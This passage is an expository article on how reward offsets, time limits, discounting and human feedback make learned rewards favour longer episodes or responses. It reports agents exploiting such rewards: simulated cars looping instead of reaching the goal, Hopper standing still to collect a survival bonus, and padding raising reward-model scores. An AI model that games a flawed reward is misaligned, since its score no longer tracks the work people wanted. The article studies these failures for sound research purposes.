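# How episode length and survival distort learned reward models

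## Rewards, episodes and the three ways of learning a reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. In chess this number is easy to choose, for example one point for a win. Nobody knows how to write down a rule for "clean the table" or "give a helpful answer", so researchers have a computer learn the reward from what people demonstrate, rate or compare. One of the many ways learned rewards go wrong is that they come out higher when an agent keeps going or a text runs longer, even though the people who gave the feedback never asked for that.

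In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone took records of people who had taught a simulated car to climb a hill by pressing one key for approval and another for disapproval. They turned each person's feedback into a reward and had agents maximise the total. The five agents they inspected drove in loops until time ran out. Reaching the top would have ended the run, so the agents would have received no more reward.

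### The terms, on a grid of nine squares

An agent on a three-by-three grid starts in the bottom left corner, moves one square at a time, and has to reach a goal in the top right. The designers give it a reward of −1 for every step, a common way to encourage an agent to finish quickly. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose its actions, which here means a direction for each square. An episode is one run of the task from start to end, and the return is the sum of the rewards over the episode. A direct route takes four steps and has a return of −4. An agent that steps backwards once needs six steps, for a return of −6, so the best policy is to take a direct route.

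Many algorithms make later rewards count for less. They multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay:

$$\text{return} = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With γ = 0.9, the direct walk has a return of about −3.4 and the six-step walk about −4.7. At γ = 0 the agent considers only the next reward, and at γ = 1 a reward a thousand steps away counts as much as the next one.

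Episodes end for two different reasons. Termination is an end that belongs to the task, such as arriving at the goal or, for a walking robot, falling over. Truncation is a cut-off from outside, as when the experimenter stops every run after 100 steps. OpenAI's Gym, a library of practice tasks, did not clearly separate the two. Its successor, which *Gymnasium* (2024) describes, reports them separately, because the learning algorithm has to do different sums. After termination there is no more reward to come, so the future is worth exactly 0. After truncation the agent could have carried on, so the algorithm fills in an estimate of what it would still have collected. Suppose the 100-step limit catches an agent two squares short of the goal. The right entry for the future is about −2. A program that confuses the two kinds of ending enters 0, and the cut-off then looks like a rescue. This was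 an easy mistake to make: the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that in July 2022 only one of Google's top four tutorials for a standard algorithm got it right. (A time limit that is part of the task itself counts as termination, but then the agent needs to see the clock.)

Theorists often use one formula for runs that end and runs that do not, by imagining that a terminated agent enters an absorbing state, which it never leaves and where every reward is zero. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, note that many algorithms for learning from demonstrations implicitly assume this zero. The assumption matters because it determines whether the agent gains more by ending the run or by continuing. If each step gives a reward of −1, the agent does better to reach the goal and end the run, but if each step gives +1, it does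 better to stay away from the goal.

That can only happen in a task with a variable horizon, where the agent's behaviour can change the number of steps in an episode. In a task with a fixed horizon, every episode has the same number of steps. The grid has a variable horizon, but it would have a fixed one if the agent had to stand on the goal square, still receiving rewards, until step 100. The documentation of the software library imitation gives two classic variable-horizon tasks as examples. In MountainCar the episode ends when the car reaches the goal at the top of the hill, so shorter episodes are better, while in CartPole it ends when a balanced pole falls, so longer episodes are better.

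### Learning the reward from people

If nobody has specified the reward of −1 per step, the agent has to learn its reward from people. One way is to record an expert walking the grid. Inverse reinforcement learning then infers a reward under which the recorded moves are optimal. There is usually more than one such reward. For example, the four-step walk is optimal under a reward of −1 per step, and also under a reward of 0 per step with +10 at the goal, provided that γ is below 1.

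In adversarial imitation learning, a classifier learns to tell the expert's steps from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for steps that the classifier mistakes for the expert's. The two train against each other, so the classifier has to find subtler differences as the agent improves. Kostrikov and colleagues report that 200 recorded steps from four demonstrations are enough for the best-known version of the method on most of a standard set of simulated-robot tasks, though the agent may then need up to 25 million steps of practice. The formula that converts the classifier's output into a reward itself affects how long episodes last.

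Other methods ask people to rate the agent while it acts. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) builds on one such framework, TAMER, in which a trainer watches the agent and sends positive or negative signals. For example, a trainer who wants a robot to come to her might reward every move toward her and withhold reward for the rest. People react late, so the program spreads each signal over the last few moves. It then fits a model that predicts the trainer's rating for any action in any situation, and this prediction can serve as the reward. Some systems use the signals directly as the reward, without fitting a model. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes one that used +0.5 for approval, −0.5 for disapproval and 0 for silence. However, it may not make sense to add up approval. *Interactive Learning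 from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) argues that a positive signal is closer to the remark "that was good" than to a quantity.

People cannot demonstrate the gait of a robot whose body is very unlike a human's, and they cannot rate thousands of hours of practice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used comparisons instead. A person watched two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and either picked the better one, called them equal, or said they couldn't compare them. Three processes ran at the same time: the agent practised on the current estimate of the reward, the program picked pairs of clips from that practice to send to the person, and the program updated the estimate to fit all the answers so far. The person had to give feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did, and about an hour of answers was enough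 to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

The step from answers to rewards uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write R(A) for the sum of the learned rewards over clip A. The probability that a person prefers A to B is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the sums. Equal sums give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Chess ratings work the same way, using the gap between two players' ratings to predict who wins. Training adjusts the rewards to make the answers people gave as probable as possible, which means minimising −log P(preferred ≻ rejected) over all the pairs. Raters sometimes make mistakes even when the case is clear, so Christiano and colleagues allowed for a 10% chance that an answer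 was random.

The formula assumes that people judge a clip by the sum of its rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) dispute this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. In the grid, at −1 per step, a clip of two moves towards the goal and a clip of two moves away from it both sum to −2, so the formula predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either. Most people would surely pick the clip in which the agent approaches the goal. Knox and colleagues propose that people respond to how far each clip falls short of the best possible play, and this predicted their human subjects' answers better. A program that uses the ordinary formula will fit such answers by giving moves towards the goal a higher reward than moves away, say 0 and −2. A clip with two good moves then sums to 0 and a clip with one good and one bad move sums to −2, so the formula predicts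 an 88% chance that a person prefers the first.

Language models learn from comparisons too. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual reward model as a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and response together. People choose between two responses to the same prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula applies as before, except that R is now a single score for the whole response instead of a sum over steps. Once the reward model is trained, the language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm shifts the language model towards responses that score well. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the algorithm maximises the score minus a penalty that grows as the language model drifts from its starting point. The whole response counts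 as one action, so an episode has one step, however long the response is.

### What it means to call length a confounder

Researchers often call length a confounder, a variable that is related to both a supposed cause and its supposed effect and so distorts the apparent link between them. Length confounds the link between a response's quality and the rater's choice if it is correlated with quality and also influences raters by itself, for instance because a hurried rater mistakes a long answer for a thorough one. But a reward model can learn to reward length instead of quality even when no rater cares about length. If the better answers in the data are mostly the longer ones, length will predict many of the choices correctly, and it is much easier to detect than quality.

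The right correction for length depends on why length and reward go together. Length may only be correlated with quality. Someone who knows a subject tends to get the answer right and also has more to say about it, but padding a wrong answer does not make it right. Ideally, the score would then be corrected to remove the effect of length. In other cases, length is a means to quality. A proof needs its steps, and a correction that removes every trace of length from the score also removes some of the credit for those steps. CartPole is the extreme case, since lasting longer is the whole task. Finally, a long episode can have a high return merely because the sum has more terms, regardless of anyone's judgement of quality, in which case the way the return is calculated needs fixing.

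### A constant that accumulates and a score that tracks length

A learned reward can fit its data perfectly and still rank whole episodes wrongly. The reward learned earlier was 0 for a move towards the goal and −2 for a move away. If we add 3 to both, the two clips sum to 6 and 4 instead of 0 and −2. The difference is still 2, so the predicted preference is still 88%. The two rewards predict the same preference for any pair of clips of equal length, but they rank whole episodes differently. Under the original reward, the direct walk has a return of 0 and the six-step walk −2. With the extra 3 per step, the direct walk gets 12 and the six-step walk 16, so the longer walk now has the higher return.

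Such a constant, added to the reward of every step before termination, is a reward offset. The reward doesn't refer to episode length, but the agent receives the constant more often if it takes more steps. Survival bias is a push towards prolonging the episode that comes from the form or offset of the reward rather than from the task. Termination bias is the opposite push, towards ending early, and it comes from rewards that are negative at every step. If a pit next to the starting square also ends the episode, with no special penalty for falling in, an agent that receives −1 per step will jump in, because its total reward is −1 after one step and −4 after four.

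A language model that receives one score per response does not have this problem. Adding 3 to every score raises each response by the same amount, so their order does not change. But length can still affect the score itself. Suppose a reward model has learned to output quality plus 0.01 for every word. Two hundred words of padding then add 2 points to a response's score and raise its predicted chance of being preferred to an equally good response from 50% to 88%. This tendency to score longer text higher than the added content deserves is called length bias, and shifting every score by a constant does not remove it.

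Comparing only responses of equal length is a natural remedy for length bias, because length then can't predict which one people choose. But equal lengths cause the reward offset problem, because they make the constant cancel out of the formula.

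## What adding a constant to every step does to behaviour

The constant that cancels out when people compare clips of equal length no longer cancels when an agent adds up rewards over whole episodes. Let T be the number of steps in an episode, and add c to the reward of each step. The undiscounted return then goes up by cT. T can vary from run to run, so what counts is the average. Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π under the original reward, and J_c(π) for its expected return once every step also pays c:

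$$J_c(\pi) = J(\pi) + c\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[T]$$

The last factor is the expected episode length under that policy. With discounting, a constant that arrives after t steps is worth only cγ^t at the start, and summing the series gives

$$J_c(\pi) = J(\pi) + c\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

The fraction is a discounted count of the steps:

| Steps in the episode | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 1 |
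|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 63.4 | 100 |
| No end | 10 | 100 | infinite |

At γ = 0.9, an agent gains almost nothing from the constant c by surviving beyond step 100, while at γ = 0.99 more than a third of the constant's total discounted value comes after that step. Discounting also makes each extra step add less than the one before, so a positive constant favours reliable survival over a gamble with the same average length. At γ = 0.9, ten certain steps are worth 6.5c, but an even chance of 1 or 19 steps is worth only 4.8c.

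The ranking of policies can change only if the added term differs between them. In a task with a fixed horizon, T is the same for every policy, so they all gain the same amount. In a task that never ends, γ^T shrinks to zero and every policy gains c/(1−γ). Knox and colleagues state that the constant is harmless if, from any given state, all paths have the same length. This condition fails when an agent can end an episode early by reaching a goal or falling over, or can lengthen an answer by adding reasoning steps that each earn a reward.

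### When the best policy reverses

An agent stands in a corridor, three steps from a goal. On each step it can move or stand still, and the episode ends when it reaches the goal or after ten steps. With a reward of −1 per step, walking straight to the goal has a return of −3, and standing still has a return of −10. Adding 2 to the reward for every step changes it to +1. The returns become 3 and 10, so the best policy is to stay away from the goal.

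A smaller constant would have done no harm. Suppose policy A has the higher original return and policy B has the longer expected episode. B overtakes A once

$$c > \frac{J(A) - J(B)}{\mathbb{E}_B[T] - \mathbb{E}_A[T]}$$

In the corridor both differences are 7, so the threshold is 1. At that value the reward at every step is 0, so both policies have the same return.

Adding a constant can change behaviour even in tasks without a goal. Suppose a simulated robot can use a fast gait, which earns 3 per step but makes it fall after 100 steps, or a slow gait, which earns 1 per step and lasts for 1,000. The slow gait earns more in total, 1,000 compared with 300. If we subtract 0.9 from every step, the fast gait earns more, 210 compared with 100. The constant affects how much speed the agent gives up to avoid falling, so someone has to decide what that tradeoff should be.

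### How large a final bonus has to be

A designer who sees an agent loitering might offer a bonus B for reaching the goal. Take a task without a time limit, where each step pays a positive reward r. An agent one step from the goal gets r + B if it goes in, and r/(1−γ) if it wanders for ever. Finishing wins only if

$$B > \frac{r}{1-\gamma} - r = \frac{\gamma r}{1-\gamma}$$

For r = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the bonus has to exceed 9.9, which is 99 times the reward for a single step. At γ = 0.999, it has to exceed 99.9, and without discounting, no finite bonus is enough.

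The distance to the goal makes no difference to this threshold. The return from arriving on step n is

$$\frac{r}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^{n-1}\left(B - \frac{\gamma r}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

If the bracketed term is positive, the agent's best policy is to arrive as early as possible. If it is negative, every delay raises the return, so the best policy is never to arrive.

A time limit makes it easier to get the agent to the goal, but not to get it there promptly. In the corridor at +1 per step, without discounting, a bonus of 8 makes walking straight to the goal worth 11, against 10 for standing still until the end. But an agent that can observe how many steps remain can collect 18 by standing still for seven steps and walking to the goal in the last three. Raising the bonus doesn't prevent this delay, since the agent gets the bonus whether it arrives early or late. With γ = 0.99, a bonus above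 99 does make early arrival best, the same threshold as without a time limit. A designer who checked only whether the agent reached the goal would miss the delay.

### Zero after the end is a choice

The discounted formula for the added reward splits into two parts:

$$c\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma} = \frac{c}{1-\gamma} - \gamma^T\frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

The first part is the same for every policy. The second is what an agent would lose if it received −c on every step from the end of the episode onwards, forever. Adding c to the reward on each live step is therefore equivalent, up to a constant, to leaving those rewards unchanged and giving a reward of −c on every step in the absorbing state.

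In the corridor, −1 per step with nothing afterwards is equivalent to 0 per step with +1 for ever after the end. Adding 2 to each step before the end gives +1 per step with nothing afterwards, which is equivalent to 0 per step with −1 for ever after the end. Reaching the goal early is now the worst outcome instead of the best, even though the reward for being there hasn't changed. The equivalence also explains why there are two common ways to reward an agent for balancing a pole: +1 for every step until the pole falls, or only a penalty when it falls. For any γ strictly between 0 and 1, the two rank all policies in the same order.

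Setting the reward for termination to zero can therefore affect behaviour. Some imitation-learning methods learn the absorbing state's reward instead of assuming it is zero. If designers assign a reward of zero to an agent's destruction, the agent's other rewards determine whether it loses any reward by being destroyed.

The discounted count can also be interpreted in terms of survival. If γ is the chance that a run continues after each step, the run stops at a random moment, and 1 − γ^T is the probability that the episode has not yet terminated by then. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) use this interpretation in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* to train simulated humans to walk. In their method, a step that breaks a limit, such as one on joint torque or foot-ground force, lowers the probability that its reward and later ones count.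 They prove that adding a constant to the reward adds exactly that constant times the probability of survival to the return scaled by 1 − γ.

Milosevic and colleagues wanted their walkers to keep a measure of effort, f, low, and wrote the reward as 1 − f. Had they used −f, the rewards could never have been positive, and an agent would have gained by breaking the limits at once, because that would have made its negative rewards count for less. Adding 1 gave the agent an incentive to survive, which let them train a model with 90 muscles without the separate optimisation that usually enforces such a constraint. The offset was useful here because staying within the limits was part of the goal.

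### Additions that leave the best policy alone

Engineers often add rewards to speed up learning, for example by paying an agent for getting closer to a goal. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, recalls how early attempts went wrong: if entering an area paid and leaving it cost nothing, the agent profited from going back again and again. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of addition that avoids this. Assign a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every state s, and give the agent an extra reward

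$$F = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

whenever it moves from s to s′. Moving to a state with higher potential pays, and moving back costs. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) describes the potential as a landscape in which no round trip brings a net benefit. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that such additions never change which policies are optimal. They also proved that any other addition can change them in some task, unless one makes further assumptions about the task.

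The proof rests on a sum in which nearly everything cancels. The potential of the second state, for instance, comes in as +γΦ(s₁) on the first step and goes out as −γΦ(s₁) on the second. Over an episode of N steps, only the two ends remain:

$$\text{shaped return} = \text{original return} + \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The starting potential Φ(s₀) doesn't depend on anything the agent does, but the final term depends on where the episode ends and how long it lasted. This term shrinks to zero in a task that never ends, but it can change the best policy in an episodic one. Grześ gives an example with two terminal states. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, the agent gets 1000γ for entering the first and 100 + 10γ for entering the second, so it chooses the first for any γ above about 0.1,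 even though the second gives more reward without shaping. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends fixes this. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that if the potential is learned, the zero has to be imposed explicitly, because learning doesn't guarantee it.

A reward offset is potential-based shaping without the requirement that the potential be zero at the end of the episode. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, note that adding c to every reward is the same as using a potential of c/(γ−1) in every state. If the potential does drop to zero at the end, the shaping term added to the final reward is c/(1−γ) instead of c.

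In the corridor with γ = 0.9, the original returns are −2.7 for walking to the goal and −6.5 for standing still. Adding 2 to every step changes them to 2.7 and 6.5, so standing still becomes better. Adding 2 to every step except the last, and 20 to the last, gives 17.3 and 13.5. Both returns are then exactly 20 above the original, and walking to the goal is best again. The extra 18 added to the last step makes up for all the later additions of 2 that the agent misses when the episode ends. It is again γr/(1−γ), with r = 2.

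Without discounting, no fixed terminal reward can cancel the effect of the added constant, because the correction needed depends on how many steps the agent gives up by ending the episode. With discounting, the correction preserves the optimal policy, but not necessarily behaviour during training. Müller and Kudenko warn that a large extra reward of the same sign at every terminal state can make an agent, early in training, rush into any terminal state it has found or avoid all of them.

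### Subtracting the average reward

Researchers shift rewards on purpose because it can speed up learning. Reinforcement learning algorithms typically estimate the value of each state, which is the return an agent can expect from there. In a task that never ends, an average reward of 1 at γ = 0.99 adds about 100 to the value of every state, and the algorithm has to learn this large number before it can distinguish the small differences between states. *Reward Centering* (2024) proposes subtracting the average of the observed rewards, which removes this shared amount. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) tested the idea with several algorithms on simulated-robot tasks that never end, and reports average improvements in the reward rate of 9% to 158%.

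In an episodic task, subtracting the average reward from every step can destroy the objective. CartPole gives a reward of +1 for every step on which the pole stays up, so the average reward is 1. After the subtraction every reward is 0, and an agent that drops the pole at once scores the same as one that balances it.

*Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems* (De Asis, Elsayed and He, 2026) repairs this with the final-step correction, which subtracts the average reward b from every reward but the last, and b/(1−γ) from the last. In CartPole at γ = 0.99, the reward is then 0 on every step except the one on which the pole falls, where it is −99. The correction works because the end of an episode can be treated as an absorbing state. The task then never ends, and adding a constant to every reward does not change which policy is best, as long as the absorbing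 state gets the constant too.

De Asis and colleagues then checked whether centring still helped. On a ten-by-ten grid with a reward of −1 per step, the centred algorithm completed clearly more episodes in the same number of steps. With a reward of 0 per step and 1 at the goal, centring made little difference. It improved results on four of five small arcade games, and the two versions performed similarly on the fifth. The comparison somewhat favours the centred version because it had an additional setting that they tuned. For the question of offsets, the proof matters more than the size of these gains because it shows that an algorithm can shift the constant freely in an episodic task if it also shifts the reward assigned after the episode ends.

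### When a time limit counts as an end

Many tasks have no natural end, but researchers still cut training episodes short so that the agent starts again from different situations. If the algorithm treats the cut-off as a true end, it sets the value of future rewards to zero, which distorts behaviour in the same way as a wrongly chosen reward for termination.

Suppose the corridor has a square on the way to the goal that gives a reward of −20, and every other step gives −1. With γ = 0.99, the discounted return for reaching the goal is about −22. If the task really ends after ten steps, standing still is better, with a return of −9.6. But if the time limit exists only in training, standing still forever has a return of −100, so the agent should cross. Treating the cut-off as a real ending teaches the agent to stand still, which is the wrong choice once it is in use.

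Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, tested a clock for the agent in tasks where the limit is real, and bootstrapping, the name for filling in an estimate of the future at the cut-off, in tasks where it is not. After a step with reward r into a state s′, the algorithm moves its estimate of the previous state's value towards

$$r + \gamma V(s')$$

where V(s′) is its current estimate for the new state. At a true end, it uses r alone. An agent that can't see the clock and treats cut-offs as ends gets both targets for the same state, depending on when it happened to be there, and learns an average that is right for neither.

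Pardo and colleagues show this on a small grid where reaching one corner gives a reward of 50 and reaching the opposite corner gives 20. Each move gives a reward of -1, standing still gives 0, and episodes last at most three steps. By their formula, an agent that isn't given the remaining time values a square two moves from the larger goal at about 31, whether it has two steps left or only one. This agent always headed for the nearest goal, even if it couldn't arrive in time. An agent given the remaining time went to the nearest goal when it could reach it and otherwise stood still. An agent trained with bootstrapping learned to go to the larger goal from anywhere, which is correct if the time limit applies only in training.

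They also found large effects on simulated robots. On Hopper, a one-legged robot that must hop forward without falling, an agent trained with bootstrapping on runs of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps. When the time limit was part of the task, an agent that could see the time remaining learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain a little distance.

Hopper also has a deliberate reward offset, a bonus for every step on which the robot stays upright. With γ = 1 and no clock, agents learned to stay in place and collect the bonus, even though hopping forward while staying upright would have earned more reward. This looks like survival bias, but the bonus may not be the only cause, because Pardo and colleagues also found that training without a clock became very unstable at γ = 1.

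Bootstrapping also changes the rule about potentials. Grześ requires a potential of zero at a time limit as well as at a true end, and so do Müller and Kudenko. That is right for an algorithm that counts no reward after the time limit. An algorithm that bootstraps there should keep the ordinary potential, because its estimate of future reward already accounts for that potential.

Handling time limits correctly does not remove a reward offset, and it can make its effects worse. In the original corridor at +1 per step and γ = 0.99, walking to the goal is worth about 3. Standing still is worth 9.6 if the tenth step is a true end, and 100 if the algorithm bootstraps there.

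## Why human feedback leaves the constant wrong or unknown

An engineer who writes a reward by hand also sets its constant, even if only by accident, but nobody chooses the constant when a program learns the reward from people. People who rate an agent's actions add one without meaning to, and it is usually positive. If they instead compare clips of equal length, their answers give no information about the constant, so it depends on technical details of the training program.

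### Trainers who praise more than they punish

People give mostly positive feedback even to agents that are doing badly. Knox and Stone cite an experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal in which people trained an agent to reach a goal. In the first quarter of the session, when the agents were generally at their worst, 16 of the 18 trainers gave positive signals more often than negative ones. Knox and Stone also checked their own records of 27 people who had taught agents to play Tetris and 19 who had taught the hill-climbing car. Of these 46 trainers, 45 gave more positive reward in total than negative, including all eight whose Tetris agents could not clear ten lines in a game. The other trainer gave equal amounts.

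If most feedback is positive, there is probably some route that returns to its starting point and on which the agent gets more praise than punishment. Knox and Stone call this the problem of positive circuits. An agent that can repeat such a circuit forever will finish only if the final bonus is large, and without discounting no bonus is large enough. With γ = 0.99 and an average reward of 0.5 per step, repeating the circuit forever gives a discounted return of about 50, which may be more than a trainer can give by pressing a key when the agent reaches the goal.

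A large enough reward offset gives harmless loops a positive total reward. In the grid from the first section, a move towards the goal has a learned reward of 0 and a move away has −2, so stepping away and back gives a total of −2. Adding an offset greater than 1 to each move makes that total positive.

Knox and Stone tested how much this matters by having agents learn from the reward models of all 19 car trainers at 15 different discount factors. The looping cars described at the start of the first section came from this test. Each agent practised for 4,000 episodes, and an episode stopped after 400 steps if the car had not reached the top. At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance over the last 500 episodes, and at γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. The agents had still learned, since with every model the agent collected more predicted human reward at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. Many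 drove well at first and then got rapidly worse, presumably because they had discovered a circuit.

Knox and Stone point out a weakness in this experiment. The trainers had given feedback to agents that considered only the next reward, so they had never seen an agent loop and had no reason to change how they taught. In a second experiment, 42 people recruited online each trained a simulated robot to find water on a grid of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 steps. Each person's robot used one of five discount factors and recalculated its plan many times per step from the latest feedback, so trainers could see the effect of their feedback and adjust it.

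Success still fell steadily as the discount factor rose. Each group had only seven to ten people, but significantly more robots reached the goal all five times at γ = 0 than at γ = 1 (p = 0.0006). Some trainers adapted. At γ = 0 all trainers gave mostly positive reward, while at 0.99 and 1 most gave mostly negative reward. One trainer in the γ = 0.9 group reported that only the punishment key seemed to work. Even so, 35 of the 42 final reward models contained at least one positive circuit, as did half of the models from trainers who had mostly punished. Within each group, the robots that never reached the goal had all received a higher ratio of praise to punishment than the robots that did.

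Trainers could avoid positive circuits by punishing every move. This works if the goal is the only way to end the episode, but if there are other ways, it favors the nearest one. Knox and Stone later tried a grid with a pit closer to the start than the goal is, where a trainer who only punishes is likely to teach the agent to enter the pit.

### The cost of a short-sighted agent

An agent with γ = 0 cannot be drawn into a circuit, because it compares only the immediate rewards of its possible actions, and adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change its choice. Researchers had relied on this effect without remarking on it. Knox and Stone found that every earlier system for learning from human reward discounted heavily, most with a γ between 0.7 and 0.9. One project used 0.99, but its steps lasted five milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only 13% of its value.

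The disadvantage is that a short-sighted agent needs feedback wherever it might go, while a far-sighted one can work out a route from a reward that only marks the goal. To measure this difference, Knox and Stone needed far-sighted agents that people could train successfully, so in a later experiment they did not end the episode at the goal. The robot went back to the start instead, and later rewards continued to count. Adding a constant to the reward then changes every policy's value by the same amount, and reaching the goal no longer stops the robot from receiving praise. With this change, robots with γ = 0.99 learned at least as well as short-sighted ones.

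Knox and Stone then tested the robots that had learned to reach the goal reliably. They first placed each one on ten squares off the shortest route. Of the 19 robots with γ = 0.99, 18 reached the goal from all ten. Next, they blocked the shortest route just before the goal. Nine of the 19 found another way, compared with one of 14 robots at γ = 0.9 and none at lower values. The second test is more convincing, because robots in different groups may have visited the off-route squares more or less often during training. Both results suggest that the robots with high γ had learned something about where they were supposed to go, while those with lower γ had learned only which moves were approved.

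Sending the agent back to the start corrects the best policy, but positive feedback can still prevent the agent from finding it. A program can keep recalculating the value of every square on a small grid, but in large tasks it has to concentrate on situations near the agent's current one. When Knox and Stone used an algorithm that does this on the never-ending grid, the median robot took 250 steps to reach the goal for the first time, instead of 70. They suspect that praise was again responsible, because all values started at zero and praise raised the values of squares the robot had already visited, which made it prefer them to unexplored ones. They therefore recommend short-sighted agents for current applications and treat far-sighted ones as a subject for research.

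### Why equal lengths hide the constant

Comparisons avoid the habit of praising too much, since a person who has to choose between two clips cannot favour both. But they also remove the information that would determine the constant. Suppose clip A has L_A steps and clip B has L_B steps. If the program adds c to the reward for every step, the Bradley–Terry formula gives

$$\log\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = R(A) - R(B) + c\,(L_A - L_B)$$

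The left-hand side is the log-odds that a person prefers A. If the clips are the same length, the last term is zero for any c, so no amount of data can determine c.

Knox and colleagues describe this as a failure of identifiability. If people judge clips by summed reward and the task has a variable horizon, even an infinite data set containing every possible pair of clips of some fixed length is not enough to recover a reward with the correct optimal policies. They also show that single-step clips give no information about γ, because there are no later rewards to discount. This makes the problem harder, since γ determines how much a constant contributes over an episode.

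The reward model still has to output specific numbers, so something other than human feedback sets the constant. Knox and colleagues list several techniques from earlier work that do this. Christiano and colleagues normalised the learned rewards, while other researchers limited them to a fixed range or penalised large parameters. These techniques make training more stable, but they are unrelated to whether the agent should finish quickly.

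Suppose the program normalises the grid's learned rewards of 0 and −2 by subtracting their average over the training clips. Whether the agent reaches the goal then depends on how well the agent in the clips was playing, even when the raters' opinions are identical. If two thirds of the moves in the clips go away from the goal, the average is −1.33, and the rewards become +1.33 for a move towards the goal and −0.67 for a move away. Stepping away and back then adds 0.67 to the agent's total reward, so without discounting it will never finish. If two thirds of the moves go towards the goal, the rewards become +0.67 and −1.33, and the same detour subtracts 0.67.

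Many researchers avoid the problem by making every episode the same length, which makes the constant harmless but also changes the task.

### What unequal lengths can reveal

When one clip is longer than the other, the constant affects the predicted preference. If c = 1 and the longer clip has two extra steps, the log-odds in its favor rise by 2, which would raise its chance of being preferred from 50% to 88%. Comparisons of clips of unequal length can therefore show whether an extra step is worth having.

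Knox and colleagues saw how much this matters when they asked people to compare three-step clips of a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. Each move carried a fuel penalty, a delivery earned 50, and hitting a sheep lost 50, with either event ending the episode. In the first batch of 1,437 comparisons, the two clips in a pair always had the same number of moves before any ending. Knox and colleagues fitted a reward to these answers with the usual formula. The best policy for that reward scored −12.7 on a scale where 0 is random driving and 1 is the best possible. A collision loses only 50 and ends the episode, so a score that low probably means the van kept driving and accumulating fuel penalties.

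A second batch of comparisons included pairs where one clip ended earlier than the other. With all 1,812 comparisons, the same formula led to near-optimal driving. Removing only the pairs with early endings brought the score back to −12.7. The people and the task were the same, so this is strong evidence that the missing constant caused the failure.

Knox and colleagues padded clips that ended early to three steps with moves in the absorbing state, and fixed the reward for those moves at zero. The program could then no longer add the same constant to every reward, because the padding had to stay at zero. However, this assumes raters attach no value to the time after an episode ends. A rater who thinks a van is free to make another delivery once it has finished may value an early ending more than the formula allows.

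Comparing clips of unequal length also gives the right constant only if raters judge by summed reward. Suppose the true reward is −1 per step, but longer clips look more impressive, which adds 1.5 per extra step to the log-odds that a rater prefers the longer clip. The fitted reward is then +0.5 per step, and the agent learns to prolong the episode. If raters instead overlook the per-step penalty, the fitted reward is 0 per step, and without discounting the agent has no incentive to finish sooner. Raters who like long clips give the same answers as raters judging a task in which lasting longer is good, so the program cannot distinguish the two cases.

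Comparisons can leave some properties of a reward unknown without causing harm. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies what different kinds of data can determine about a reward. If the reward is partly random, for example, comparisons of expected returns do not show how widely it varies around its average, but an agent that maximises expected return does not need to know this. The offset, however, matters because it can change which policy is best. Knox and colleagues point out that Skalse and colleagues assume the reward is zero after an episode ends, which is also the assumption behind the padding.

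Another way to fix the constant is to ask about one item at a time, against a fixed standard. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) does this for reward models that output both a score for a response and a measure of how much opinions about it vary. Comparisons alone cannot determine these two numbers, but the paper proves that they can be identified given the probability that each response clears each of two fixed thresholds. With the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula, where the amount of variation is fixed, one threshold would be enough, because adding a constant to every score would change each response's probability of clearing it. For a per-step reward, the corresponding question is whether the next few steps are better than stopping now.

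### Judging clips by regret

Knox and colleagues give the name regret to a clip's shortfall from the best possible play, which they think people respond to instead of summed reward. Write V*(s) for the highest return an agent can get from state s. If nothing in the task is random and there is no discounting, then

$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \left[\text{sum of rewards} + V^*(\text{end})\right]$$

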